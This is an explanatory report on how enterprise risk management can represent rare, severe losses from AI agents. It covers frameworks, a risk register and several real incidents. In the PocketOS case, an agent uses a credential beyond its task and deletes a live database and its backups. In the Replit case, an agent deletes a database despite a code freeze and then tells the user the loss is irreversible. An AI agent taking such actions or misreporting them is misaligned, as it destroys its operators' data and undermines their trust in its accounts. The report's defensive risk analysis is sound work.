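# Enterprise risk management and tail risks from deployed AI agents

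## What enterprise risk management is, and what a tail risk from an AI agent is

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the process by which a whole firm identifies, rates, treats, monitors and reports its risks. The firm puts all its risks on one list and compares them, so that senior managers and the board can decide where money and attention should go. Without ERM, each department manages its own kind of risk with its own scales and paperwork. For example, the treasury handles currency losses, the safety office handles accidents, and IT handles cyberattacks. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes ERM as managing a portfolio of related risks, including financial, legal, operational, reputational and strategic ones. The Institute of Internal Auditors'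 *Statements of Position*, reissued in July 2026, treats ERM as a coordinated set of activities rather than the job of a single function.

Tone at the Top's *What Boards Need to Know About ERM Oversight* (2026) reports a survey in which 59% of ERM programmes ran on simple tools such as word processors and spreadsheets, and only 21% of respondents used an integrated software platform.

### The process

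The best-known description of the process is *Risk management* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which practitioners call ISO 31000. It is guidance, and ISO offers no certification against it. A third edition is in draft. Quinn and colleagues observe that the well-known frameworks generally take similar approaches, so the steps in ISO 31000 are a fair guide to what firms do whichever framework they pick.

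Before listing any risks, a firm establishes the context. It decides what it is assessing (the whole business, one project, or one system) and surveys its surroundings. It also sets its risk criteria, which cover how much and what type of risk it may take, how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will count several risks that arise together or in sequence. Every later step depends on these choices.

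The next step is identification, in which the firm finds, recognises and describes events that could help or hinder its objectives. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers gains as well as losses, but only losses matter here. Firms should list risks whether or not they control the source, including a supplier's breakdown as well as their own mistakes.

In the analysis step, the firm estimates how likely each event is and how bad it would be. It also considers how well existing controls work, how events connect, and how much confidence the estimates deserve. ISO says that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and suggests combining techniques in such cases. The 2018 text does not specify which ones, but the only entry in its bibliography is a companion standard on assessment techniques.

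Evaluation means comparing those results with the criteria from the first step. The firm may then do nothing further, keep its existing controls, study the risk more closely, look for ways to treat it, or reconsider the objective that created it.

Risk treatment is anything a firm can do about a risk. The firm can avoid the risk by dropping the activity, remove the source, make the event less likely, reduce the consequences, share the loss through contracts or insurance, or keep the risk by informed decision. It can also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. The risk that remains after controls is called residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. ISO warns that a control may not have the effect its designers assumed, and that a treatment can introduce new risks. Both warnings matter a good deal for software.

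In monitoring and reporting, the firm checks at every stage whether its estimates are still accurate and its controls still work, records what it finds, and passes the results to decision-makers, up to the board. ISO presents the steps in sequence but expects firms to repeat them, consulting the people affected throughout.

### The register, the heat map and risk appetite

A risk register is a firm's list of identified risks, each with a description, a rating, an owner and a planned response. The owner is a named person who has the authority to manage the risk and is accountable for it. A large firm keeps many registers, one for each important system or department. Quinn and colleagues describe how senior staff combine these registers, convert the entries to common scales and rank them to produce a risk profile, a prioritised list of the most significant risks. The complete inventory stays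 at lower levels of the firm. Directors therefore see only a selection, and a risk that ranks low in its own department may never reach them.

Firms usually rank risks on a heat map, a coloured grid of likelihood against severity, where severity is the size of the loss if the event happens. In a common version, staff score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores, and the product decides whether the cell is green, amber or red. Heat maps have defects, which are discussed with the rating step. Expected loss expresses the same idea in money. It is each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes.

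Risk appetite is the amount and kind of loss a board says the firm is willing to risk. Under *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for public bodies, the board sets the appetite, and managers compare each analysed risk with it to see where they need to act. Appetite statements tend to be broad, so firms add narrower tolerances. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes. The firm can check whether it is within the tolerance by timing interruptions. The measurements used for such checks include key risk indicators, which are meant to warn that a risk is rising.

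### Who does what

Most descriptions of who does what in risk management follow the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Business units, the first line, run the operations and own and manage the risks that come with them. The second line is the risk function, whose specialists advise the business units, monitor them and challenge their judgements. Internal audit, the third line, independently checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and answers to the board. The board sets the risk appetite and oversees all three lines. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the July 2026 revision kept this core structure.

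At a firm that uses AI agents to handle customer refunds, the head of customer service owns the risk of wrong refunds. The risk function asks whether that person has rated the risk honestly. Internal audit tests whether the refund limits in the policy exist in the software.

The lines are less separate than they look in the diagram. The IIA's earlier paper on the model states that the second line belongs to management and is never fully independent of it, whatever the reporting arrangements. Internal audit normally gives the board an outside view of the risk process, but it loses its independence on any activity it has helped to run. This is common. In the North American survey that Tone at the Top cites, 34% of chief audit executives said they were also responsible for the ERM programme in 2025.

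### Tail risks and AI agents

A tail risk is the risk of a loss that is unlikely in any given year but large enough to threaten the firm, or to seriously harm customers or bystanders even if the firm is not in danger. The name comes from the graph of possible losses, where these losses fall in the thin end, or tail, of the curve. How large a loss must be to count depends on who bears it. A big bank could absorb a $200 million loss in a bad quarter, but the same loss would put many smaller companies out of business.

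If the years are independent, an event with a 1% chance each year has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in ten years and about a 26% chance in thirty. Few managers hold the same post long enough to see such an event, and it is easy to misread its low annual probability as "will not happen".

Tail risks matter most when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. A firm can then average its losses carefully over many quiet years and still have seen very little of what the risk will cost it in the long run.

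An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software or the world with little human input. A customer service chatbot drafts a reply for a person to act on, while an agent doing the same job looks up the order, applies the refund policy and sends the money. The damage an agent can do depends heavily on the permissions the firm has given it. An agent with access only to the refund system can send refunds it shouldn't, but one that also has access to the database and its backups can delete both. The cause might be a misread instruction, text an attacker has hidden in a customer's email, or a flaw in the underlying model.

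Agents also differ from a human workforce in how their errors combine. Different clerks make different mistakes, but all copies of an agent run on the same model with the same instructions, so one fault can appear in all of them at about the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### An example firm

Suppose a firm could absorb a loss of up to $150 million in a year but would need a rescue to survive a larger one. Its agents take 10 million actions a year, or about 27,000 a day, such as issuing a refund, sending a message or changing a record. The firm's risks include the following three.

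Scenario A is wrong refunds. An agent pays customers money they are not owed, 1,000 times a year, at $500 each.

In Scenario B, an agent deletes the customer database and its backups. The assumed probability is 1% a year and the assumed loss is $200 million.

Scenario C is an outage at a software supplier, with a probability of 20% a year and a cost of $5 million.

| Scenario | How often | Severity | Expected loss per year | Severity as a share of what the firm can absorb |
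|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong refunds | 1,000 a year | $500 each | $0.5 million | 0.3% (a full year's refunds) |
| B: database and backups deleted | 1% a year | $200 million | $2 million | 133% |
| C: supplier outage | 20% a year | $5 million | $1 million | 3% |

Only B threatens the firm's survival. The firm could survive wrong refunds at ten times the usual rate, which would cost $5 million, and it could survive a supplier outage every year. B costs nothing in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year it costs $50 million more than the firm can bear.

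B has the largest expected loss, but expected loss doesn't show how B differs in kind from the other two risks. A manager who looked only at that column would see three modest figures, the largest a little over 1% of what the firm can absorb. The ranking is also sensitive to the probability estimates. If the true probability of B were 0.1% a year, its expected loss would fall to $200,000, the smallest of the three, but the deletion would still be fatal to the firm.

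The scenarios also differ in how much the firm can learn from its logs. A thousand wrong refunds in 10 million actions is one in every 10,000, so the firm sees a few each day and can count them. A 1% annual chance of B is roughly one such deletion per billion actions, or one per century at the present rate. The firm could not have estimated that chance from its logs, so the 1% is an assumption of the example.

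### What it means to represent a risk

A firm can have an entry for "AI risk" in its register and still have no useful record of scenario B. From here on, an entry "represents" a risk only if it describes the event, ranks it correctly against other events, and changes a decision.

The description of a risk has to be specific enough that a reader could tell whether the event had happened. "An agent with administrator credentials deletes the customer database and all backups" is specific enough, and it describes only B. "Operational and reputational harm from AI" would cover both A and B, and a manager who read it would probably think of the refunds.

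With the numbers given, B must rank above A and C because it has the largest expected loss and poses the greatest threat to the firm. A rating method that ranks the supplier outage above B contains an error.

An entry can pass the test about decisions even if the firm examines the risk carefully and reasonably decides to live with it. ISO counts keeping a risk by informed decision as a form of treatment. Such a decision passes if someone with the authority to act saw the $200 million and the 1% and would have chosen differently had the figures been different enough. An entry fails if the firm would have given its agents the same permissions, bought the same insurance and kept the same backups without it.

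These expectations of ERM come from the field itself. According to ISO, risk identification is meant to find, recognise and describe risks, and risk evaluation is meant to support decisions.

This report examines whether the ordinary tools of ERM can represent scenario B, and what would have to change at the steps where they cannot. It follows the order in which a firm would do the work. The firm first chooses a framework, writes the agent failure into the register and rates it on a heat map. A sound rating needs estimates of how often an agent will fail badly and how large the loss could be, and banks have long tried to make the second estimate. The next topics are failures that hit many agents or firms at once and whether insurance covers them, followed by the limits a firm can set on its agents, its monitoring between reviews and its report to the board. After these steps, the report reviews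 the evidence on whether firms with stronger risk management lost less in past crises. Older tail risks serve as comparisons along the way: the Macondo oil-well blowout of 2010, rare bank losses, the trading failure at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Covid-19 pandemic.

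## Choosing a framework: what standards and supervisors say about agents

A risk management framework is a published set of principles and steps that a firm adopts so that all its departments manage risk in the same way. The example firm can choose one or more from several. For scenario B, in which an agent deletes the customer database and its backups, it matters whether a framework covers AI agents, whether it prescribes a way to handle rare and severe losses, and whether it is binding. Most of the leading frameworks cover agents, some only because they cover every kind of risk. None prescribes a method for a loss like B, and hardly any are binding.

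### General frameworks

ISO presents ISO 31000 as a common approach to any type of risk, in any industry and for any activity. That includes agents, although the 2018 edition never mentions them. The 2018 edition lets the firm choose its assessment techniques, though the third edition could change this. According to ISO, comments on the committee draft of the third edition closed on 1 March 2026, and the 2018 edition remains current until it is replaced.

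The main alternative is a voluntary ERM framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a US body funded by five accounting, finance and audit associations. The framework, last revised in 2017, has 20 principles and ties risk management more closely to strategy than ISO 31000 does. Managers assess the severity of each risk, rank the risks and then look at them together as a portfolio. In ranking them, managers may consider how fast a risk would strike and how long the firm would take to recover. Both criteria would raise B's rank, since an agent could delete the records in minutes and the firm might need months to rebuild them. But COSO lets each firm decide how much weight to give each criterion, and a firm may choose to give them none.

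### Frameworks written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Unlike ISO 31000, it contains requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that a firm meets them. The firm must have a process for assessing AI risks and must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. These requirements cover agents, which count as AI systems. The law generally doesn't require a firm to hold the certificate, though a large customer can demand one in a contract. The certificate is evidence that the firm has a working process for managing AI, but not that the process found B or that the firm could survive it.

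In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Like a heat map, it treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST advises firms to document the risks they cannot measure, which would keep B in the firm's records even if nobody could put a number on it. It also advises them to safely stop developing or using a system when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. NIST doesn't explain how a firm would establish that a catastrophic risk is present before anything has gone wrong, which is the main difficulty with a risk like B.

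NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies through supplements called profiles. Its profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks and predates the wide use of agents in business. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published an unofficial profile for agents in early 2026.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is written specifically for agents and is also voluntary. The authority advises firms to assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, and to consider factors such as which systems the agent can reach, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions can be undone. A firm that worked through those factors would probably notice scenario B, because an agent that can write to both the database and the backups is risky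 on each of them. The firm would still need its own method for weighing a 1% chance of a $200 million loss against the agent's benefits.

### COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI

In February 2026, COSO published new guidance for firms that use generative AI, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026). It keeps all 17 principles of COSO's 2013 internal control framework and explains how to apply each one to AI. That framework is narrower than the ERM framework and covers the checks that keep a firm's operations, reporting and legal compliance reliable. The guidance sorts AI systems into eight types by capability, one of which, "workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution", covers agents.

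Much of the advice would help a firm keep track of B. For each use of AI, managers should write risk scenarios that combine likelihood and impact, and ask "what if" questions to uncover hidden dependencies and unusual cases. They should update the risk register whenever a model, its data sources or its settings change, without waiting for the annual review. They should also reassess the risk before any significant change takes effect, including a supplier's. This is good advice for a firm with agents, because a supplier can replace the model behind all of them overnight, and any existing estimate of B's probability was made for the old model.

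Emett also recommends choosing controls based on what effect an error could have, how fast harm could spread and how hard it would be to detect. These criteria are better suited to the risk of a sudden deletion than an average error rate is.

The guidance is much less helpful on rare losses. It doesn't explain how to handle a scenario whose likelihood is too low to estimate from the firm's records, or how to rank such a scenario against frequent small errors. Emett does single out three types of capability for closer risk assessment because a missed risk there would be particularly severe, but agents are not among them. The three are data transformation, automated transaction processing, and the retrieval and summarising of information.

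Appendix B, which sets out risks and controls for each capability type, is where a firm would look for help with B. The entry for agents deals mainly with how they route work between people. Its example risks are:

- routing that breaks the separation of duties, meaning that one person or system ends up able to both perform and approve a task
- company policy applied wrongly because of faulty logic
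- changes to the routing settings that nobody approved
- priorities that nobody can explain

The firm should test the routing on edge cases, simulate changes before they go live and require several people to approve them. Edge-case tests might reveal a dangerous deletion if someone thought to include that case, but Appendix B has no test for the largest loss an agent could cause, no limit on irreversible actions and no disaster recovery exercise.

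The suggested metrics for agents have the same gap. They include the percentage of automatically approved transactions that follow the rules, how often staff override the agent, and the number of separation-of-duties conflicts. Suppose the example firm tracked a similar figure, the share of all agent actions that were correct. In an ordinary year, 1,000 of its 10 million actions are wrong refunds, so the figure is 99.99%. If an agent also deleted the database and backups, the total would rise to 1,001 wrong actions and the figure would still be 99.99%.

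The example cases are all mistakes a team could fix. An AI tool misreads a supplier's discount, a wrong currency setting delays the month-end accounts by two days, and an agent sends an audit file to a junior employee. These cases are realistic and probably common, but a reader who learned about AI risk from them would picture scenario A rather than scenario B.

Emett leaves established IT controls such as network security out of the COSO guidance but states that firms still need them. Good backup controls might prevent B without AI guidance. However, a firm that designed its backup procedures for human administrators may never have checked whether an agent's credentials also give access to the backups, and the guidance for agents doesn't prompt it to check.

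### What US bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have been writing about faulty models for longer than most regulators, so their guidance is relevant even though the example firm is not a bank. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The agencies are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

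The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from its guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would have fitted agents poorly anyway, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A bank can check a credit-scoring model by comparing its estimates with later defaults, but an agent that changes or deletes records causes harm through its actions and may produce no estimate to check.

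A bank that uses agents therefore has to rely on its general risk management. *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the AI vendor Roval AI, quotes the sentence after the exclusion, where the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it does cover, and the OCC states that it will not criticise a bank for failing to comply.

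The agencies also promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk in general and banks' use of AI, including agents. By early December 2026, there was no clear sign that they had issued it.

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. On 4 November the OCC introduced *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers the agents that banks already use.

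The OCC (2026) suggests that banks could tighten controls as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, and may classify AI by those consequences rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the example firm should worry more about an agent with database credentials than about a more advanced chatbot without them.

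Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility, the scope of the agent's permissions and its connections to other systems among the factors a bank may consider. The law firm also reports that monitoring may address average performance as well as "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". That phrase describes scenario B well and is the clearest reference to tail risk in any of these documents, although monitoring for such events is only something a bank "may" do.

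The OCC's treatment of risk categories, however, could lead a firm to overlook a fatal loss. The OCC says that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and that banks need not set a separate risk appetite for it, because AI adds to or changes risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. It also says that the framework implies no requirement to add up AI risk across those categories. Suppose the $200 million loss in scenario B consisted of $90 million in rebuilding costs and lost business, $60 million in legal penalties and $50 million in customer debts that the firm could no longer prove. The firm can absorb $150 million, so if three managers each recorded only their own share, each would report a survivable loss. Somebody would have to add the three together to see that the event would be fatal.

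The OCC framework is no more binding on banks than the April guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC still expects banks to conduct all their activities safely, soundly and lawfully, whatever technology they use, so a bank that lost its customer records to an agent couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the model risk guidance didn't cover agents.

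Pressure for more oversight is growing. The umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers for AI examinations, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agents out of their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Six people familiar with the matter said bank regulators are also stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

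### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Does it cover agents? | What it offers for rare, severe losses | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Yes, as it covers any risk | Firms consider severity and choose their own technique | No |
| COSO ERM framework (2017) | Yes, as it covers any risk | Firms may rank risks by speed and recovery time | No |
| COSO guidance on generative AI (2026) | Yes, as a capability type | Scenarios that combine likelihood and impact | No |
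| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Yes, as AI systems | A required assessment of AI risks and impacts | Only if a firm seeks certification or a contract demands it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Yes, as AI systems | Advice to record unmeasurable risks and to stop when catastrophic ones are present | No |
| Singapore's framework (2026) | Yes, specifically | Advice to limit an agent's access and consider whether its actions are reversible | No |
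| US model risk guidance (2026) | No | Nothing for agents | No |
| OCC examiner framework (2026) | Yes | Monitoring may include low-frequency, harmful events | No |

### Are general frameworks enough?

Some commentators think firms and supervisors already have what they need. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can use existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, in American Banker, suggests that the agencies left agents out because the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, and stresses that existing expectations for risk management still apply.

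There is a good case for managing agents under a general standard such as ISO 31000. Human administrators could always delete a database, and firms have long known how to restrict passwords, keep backups separate and rehearse a recovery. ISO 31000 lets them apply that knowledge to agents. Detailed rules also go out of date. Rules written for the chatbots of 2023 would have dealt mostly with wrong or offensive answers and might have missed agents that can delete data. A general standard avoids this problem because it isn't tied to one kind of system.

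A firm can follow a general standard at every step and still miss tail risks. Matthew Leitch, a British risk consultant, reviewed the first edition of ISO 31000 in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. He found it unclear and impossible to comply with, thought it could lead to illogical decisions, and complained that it contained little about probability, data or models. ISO has since rewritten and shortened the text, so some of his criticisms no longer apply. The one about probability and data mostly still does, because the 2018 edition leaves the choice of technique to the firm.

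Suppose the example firm applies ISO 31000 conscientiously. It sets its criteria and consults its staff, who identify "errors by AI agents" as a risk. Analysts go through a year of logs and find the wrong refunds of scenario A. Managers judge the cost acceptable, cap the size of each refund, and review the error rate every month. The firm has completed every step without considering the deletion in scenario B. Even ten years of logs would probably not have helped, because they would most likely contain no such deletion.

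The firm identified its risks badly, as a defender of ISO 31000 would point out, and no standard can make people think. But it's hard to say which part of the standard the firm broke, because it used the information it had, analysed it and acted on the result. If careful and careless analyses both satisfy a standard, a director who hears that the firm follows it learns very little about whether anyone considered B. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes a related complaint, that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agents themselves.

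This objection is strong, but it doesn't show that regulators should prescribe a method. Bank regulators once let large banks use their own models, under detailed rules, to calculate capital for rare operational losses, and later abandoned the approach. A firm can do better by adopting a general framework and adding a few strict rules of its own.

### What the example firm could add

Such rules fit naturally among the firm's risk criteria. The firm could require each agent's owner to write down the worst outcome that the agent's permissions allow, before anyone discusses how likely it is. That outcome would be a limited loss of money for an agent that can only issue capped refunds, and scenario B for an agent that can write to the database and the backups.

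The firm could then send every outcome above a fixed cost to the board, regardless of its probability. With a threshold of $75 million, half of what the firm can absorb, B would go to the board and the supplier outage would not. An error in the probability estimate couldn't change that, which is useful because B's probability is so uncertain. One person would have to total each event's cost across all categories before comparing it with the threshold, and the owner would repeat this whenever the supplier changed the model or the firm changed the agent's permissions.

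The drawback of these rules is that people can imagine any number of disasters, and a board that receives too many scenarios will stop reading them. To prevent this, the firm could require each scenario to describe a route that exists in its systems, such as a set of credentials that reaches both the database and the backups. Its engineers can test whether the route exists.

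## Writing an agent failure into the risk register

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database at PocketOS with one command. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The loss was far smaller than in scenario B, but it happened in a similar way, so the case is a good guide to what a register entry for an agent failure has to contain.

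### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he published on X the next day. He describes these steps:

1. On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers don't use.
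2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had did not work.
3. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
4. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that proves a program has permission to act, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage.
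5. The agent sent Railway one delete command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

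Crane wrote in his post that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, but by then his customers were working again from the old backup, with three months of records missing. Many reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, describe this slightly differently, as a 30-hour outage.

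Railway then recovered the data, about two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from when the two made contact. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Railway says the customer has all of it back.

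Railway also confirmed the central part of Crane's story. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. He adds that Railway's dashboard held every deletion for 48 hours, but the older route the agent used deleted storage immediately. He disagrees with Crane about the backups, saying that the command made them look unavailable on screen and that Railway also kept disaster copies at another site.

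Crane is the only source for the nine seconds, the routine task and the credential mismatch. The agent's reason for deleting the volume is even less certain. When Crane asked for one, the agent produced a long apology that listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An agent would probably write a plausible apology whether or not it matched the real cause. A risk manager can record that the agent deleted the volume without being told to, but should treat its explanation as a guess.

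Crane and Railway also disagree about the token, and the details affect which controls would have worked. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds but concedes that the token creation process didn't make it obvious which to pick. According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critique of Crane's account, even the narrowest of the ordinary tokens could do anything within one environment. A token for changing web addresses in the live system could therefore also delete the live storage. Narrower tokens would have looked like a sensible control in a risk register but would not have blocked this path.

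Public incident databases are a natural source for register entries, but they can be unreliable on details like these. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, reports "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. The entry that mentions PocketOS on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page is equally short but includes both the recovery and the token's broad permissions. A firm that relied on the OECD summary would overstate the loss and miss the token's permissions, the most useful fact about the cause.

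### Two similar deletions

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't reverse the deletion, but he recovered the data by hand. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones.

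The other case involved DataTalks.Club and its founder, Alexey Grigorev. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* describes how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran commands that deleted the live systems and their backups during a server migration in 2026. The summary doesn't mention a recovery, but that is only weak evidence that there was none, given what the same monitor left out about PocketOS.

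All three losses were small, far below $200 million or the failure of a large firm. The victims were two small businesses and a man running an experiment, and at least two of the three got their data back. The cases are evidence that an agent can take the path to scenario B, but they provide little evidence of how often that would happen at a firm with better controls or how much the firm would lose.

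Large organisations can also lose a database and its copies together. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the cloud systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). The fund's copies in more than one region did not protect it, but a backup with a different company did. The article doesn't blame an AI agent, and the example firm could suffer the same loss without one.

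### How an ordinary error becomes a large loss

A tired engineer could also have guessed wrongly about which storage was safe to delete. The agent's environment made this ordinary error damaging.

The agent needed access only to a test environment, but in practice it could use any credential it could read. The rule suggested earlier was that each agent's owner should write down the worst outcome its permissions allow. An owner at PocketOS who considered only the permissions the company had meant to grant would have missed the deletion. The owner also has to include credentials the agent could find, so someone has to search the files it can open.

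The deletion took nine seconds, so even a supervisor who reviewed the agent's work every minute could not have stopped it. It was also hard to reverse. If the 48-hour delay had applied to the agent's command as it did to deletions made in the dashboard, PocketOS would have lost only a few minutes to the same mistake. Railway has since extended the delay to all deletions.

Four safeguards also failed together at PocketOS: written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands, a test environment separate from the live one, a token intended for one harmless purpose, and backups. Leib quotes Crane as saying afterwards, "I thought we were protected." But the token gave access from the test environment to the live system and to the volume that held the backups, and the written rules were only text that the model was supposed to follow.

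### Turning "AI error" into a full entry

Many firms would record all this in one line, such as "AI error: agents may make mistakes that cause financial or reputational loss." The head of customer service would own it, and the response would be to monitor accuracy and cap refunds.

At the example firm, a line that broad would cover both wrong refunds (scenario A) and the deletion of the database and its backups (scenario B), so no single rating of likelihood and severity could fit both. A manager who rated it with refunds in mind would also plan a response for refunds, such as a refund cap. The cap would not stop a deletion, and the head of customer service probably could not change who can access the backups.

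A proper entry for scenario B could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | An agent meets an error during routine work and treats deletion as the fix. A hidden instruction from an attacker or a faulty model update could also start the path. |
| Path | The agent finds an administrator credential in a file it can read. The credential works on both the live database and the backup store, and neither delays a deletion or requires a second person's approval. |
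| Event | The agent deletes the customer database and all backups. |
| Consequence for the firm | $200 million: $90 million in rebuilding costs and lost business, $60 million in legal penalties and $50 million in debts the firm can no longer prove. The firm can absorb $150 million. |
| Consequence for others | Customers lose their records and may be unable to prove payments or claims. |
| Owner | The chief technology officer, who can withdraw the credential, change the backups and stop the agents. |
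| Assumptions | No usable copy exists beyond the credential's reach. The cloud provider cannot restore the data. The 1% is a judgement and does not come from a count. |
| Planned response | Remove the credential, keep one backup under a separate account, and rehearse a full recovery. |
| Review | Whenever the model, the agents' permissions or the backup system changes. |

The entry separates the cause from the event because the firm controls them differently. The firm may never be able to stop an agent from misreading an error, since that depends on a model it didn't build, but it can remove the credential in an afternoon. Engineers can also check the path the entry describes. If they find that the credential doesn't reach the backups, the firm should rewrite the entry or close it.

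The assumptions need the same checking. Crane held two false beliefs that he would have had to test when writing a register entry. He underestimated the risk because he thought the token could only manage domains. After the deletion, he thought the three-month-old backup was the best he could get, which made the loss look larger than it was. Asking the provider in advance what it could restore, and how quickly, might have saved his customers a weekend of manual work.

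A long entry takes more work than a single line, and a firm cannot write one for every risk. It can keep long entries for events above the board threshold suggested earlier ($75 million at the example firm) and write a short entry for wrong refunds.

### Finding the paths

A firm that doesn't know where to start could work through a published list of AI risks. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 taxonomies and say that almost all of them only name risks. Their own, from the auditing company Eticas, has 70 subcategories and ten main categories, one of which is agentic AI.

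Its most useful idea for a register is to separate a risk from the mechanisms that produce it. In its worked example, the risk is a leak of personal data. A model might repeat something a user typed, recall something from its training data, or mix up two customers. Eticas has tests for the first two mechanisms and lists the third as a gap. The example firm could do the same with scenario B by listing several mechanisms under one event and marking the untested ones.

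Eticas's severity scoring suits scenario B less well because it starts from how often a test fails. In the worked example, GPT-4 leaked email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the prompts grew more hostile, and Eticas based the grade on the worst result. This is sensible because an average of 45% would hide the difference between a model that resists casual requests and one that resists determined ones. But an agent that deletes a database once in a billion actions would get a very low score on such a scale. The taxonomy allows a higher score in regulated settings, where a single proven leak may be serious enough to justify one, and an auditor would need a similar exception for scenario B.

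Taxonomies help people remember kinds of risk. To find the particular path through a firm's own systems, safety engineers use other methods.

#### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from an event to its possible causes. The analyst writes the event at the top, such as "agent deletes database and backups", and asks what would have to happen first. Conditions are joined with an AND gate if all of them must hold, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst keeps breaking them down until the remaining events are simple enough to check or estimate.

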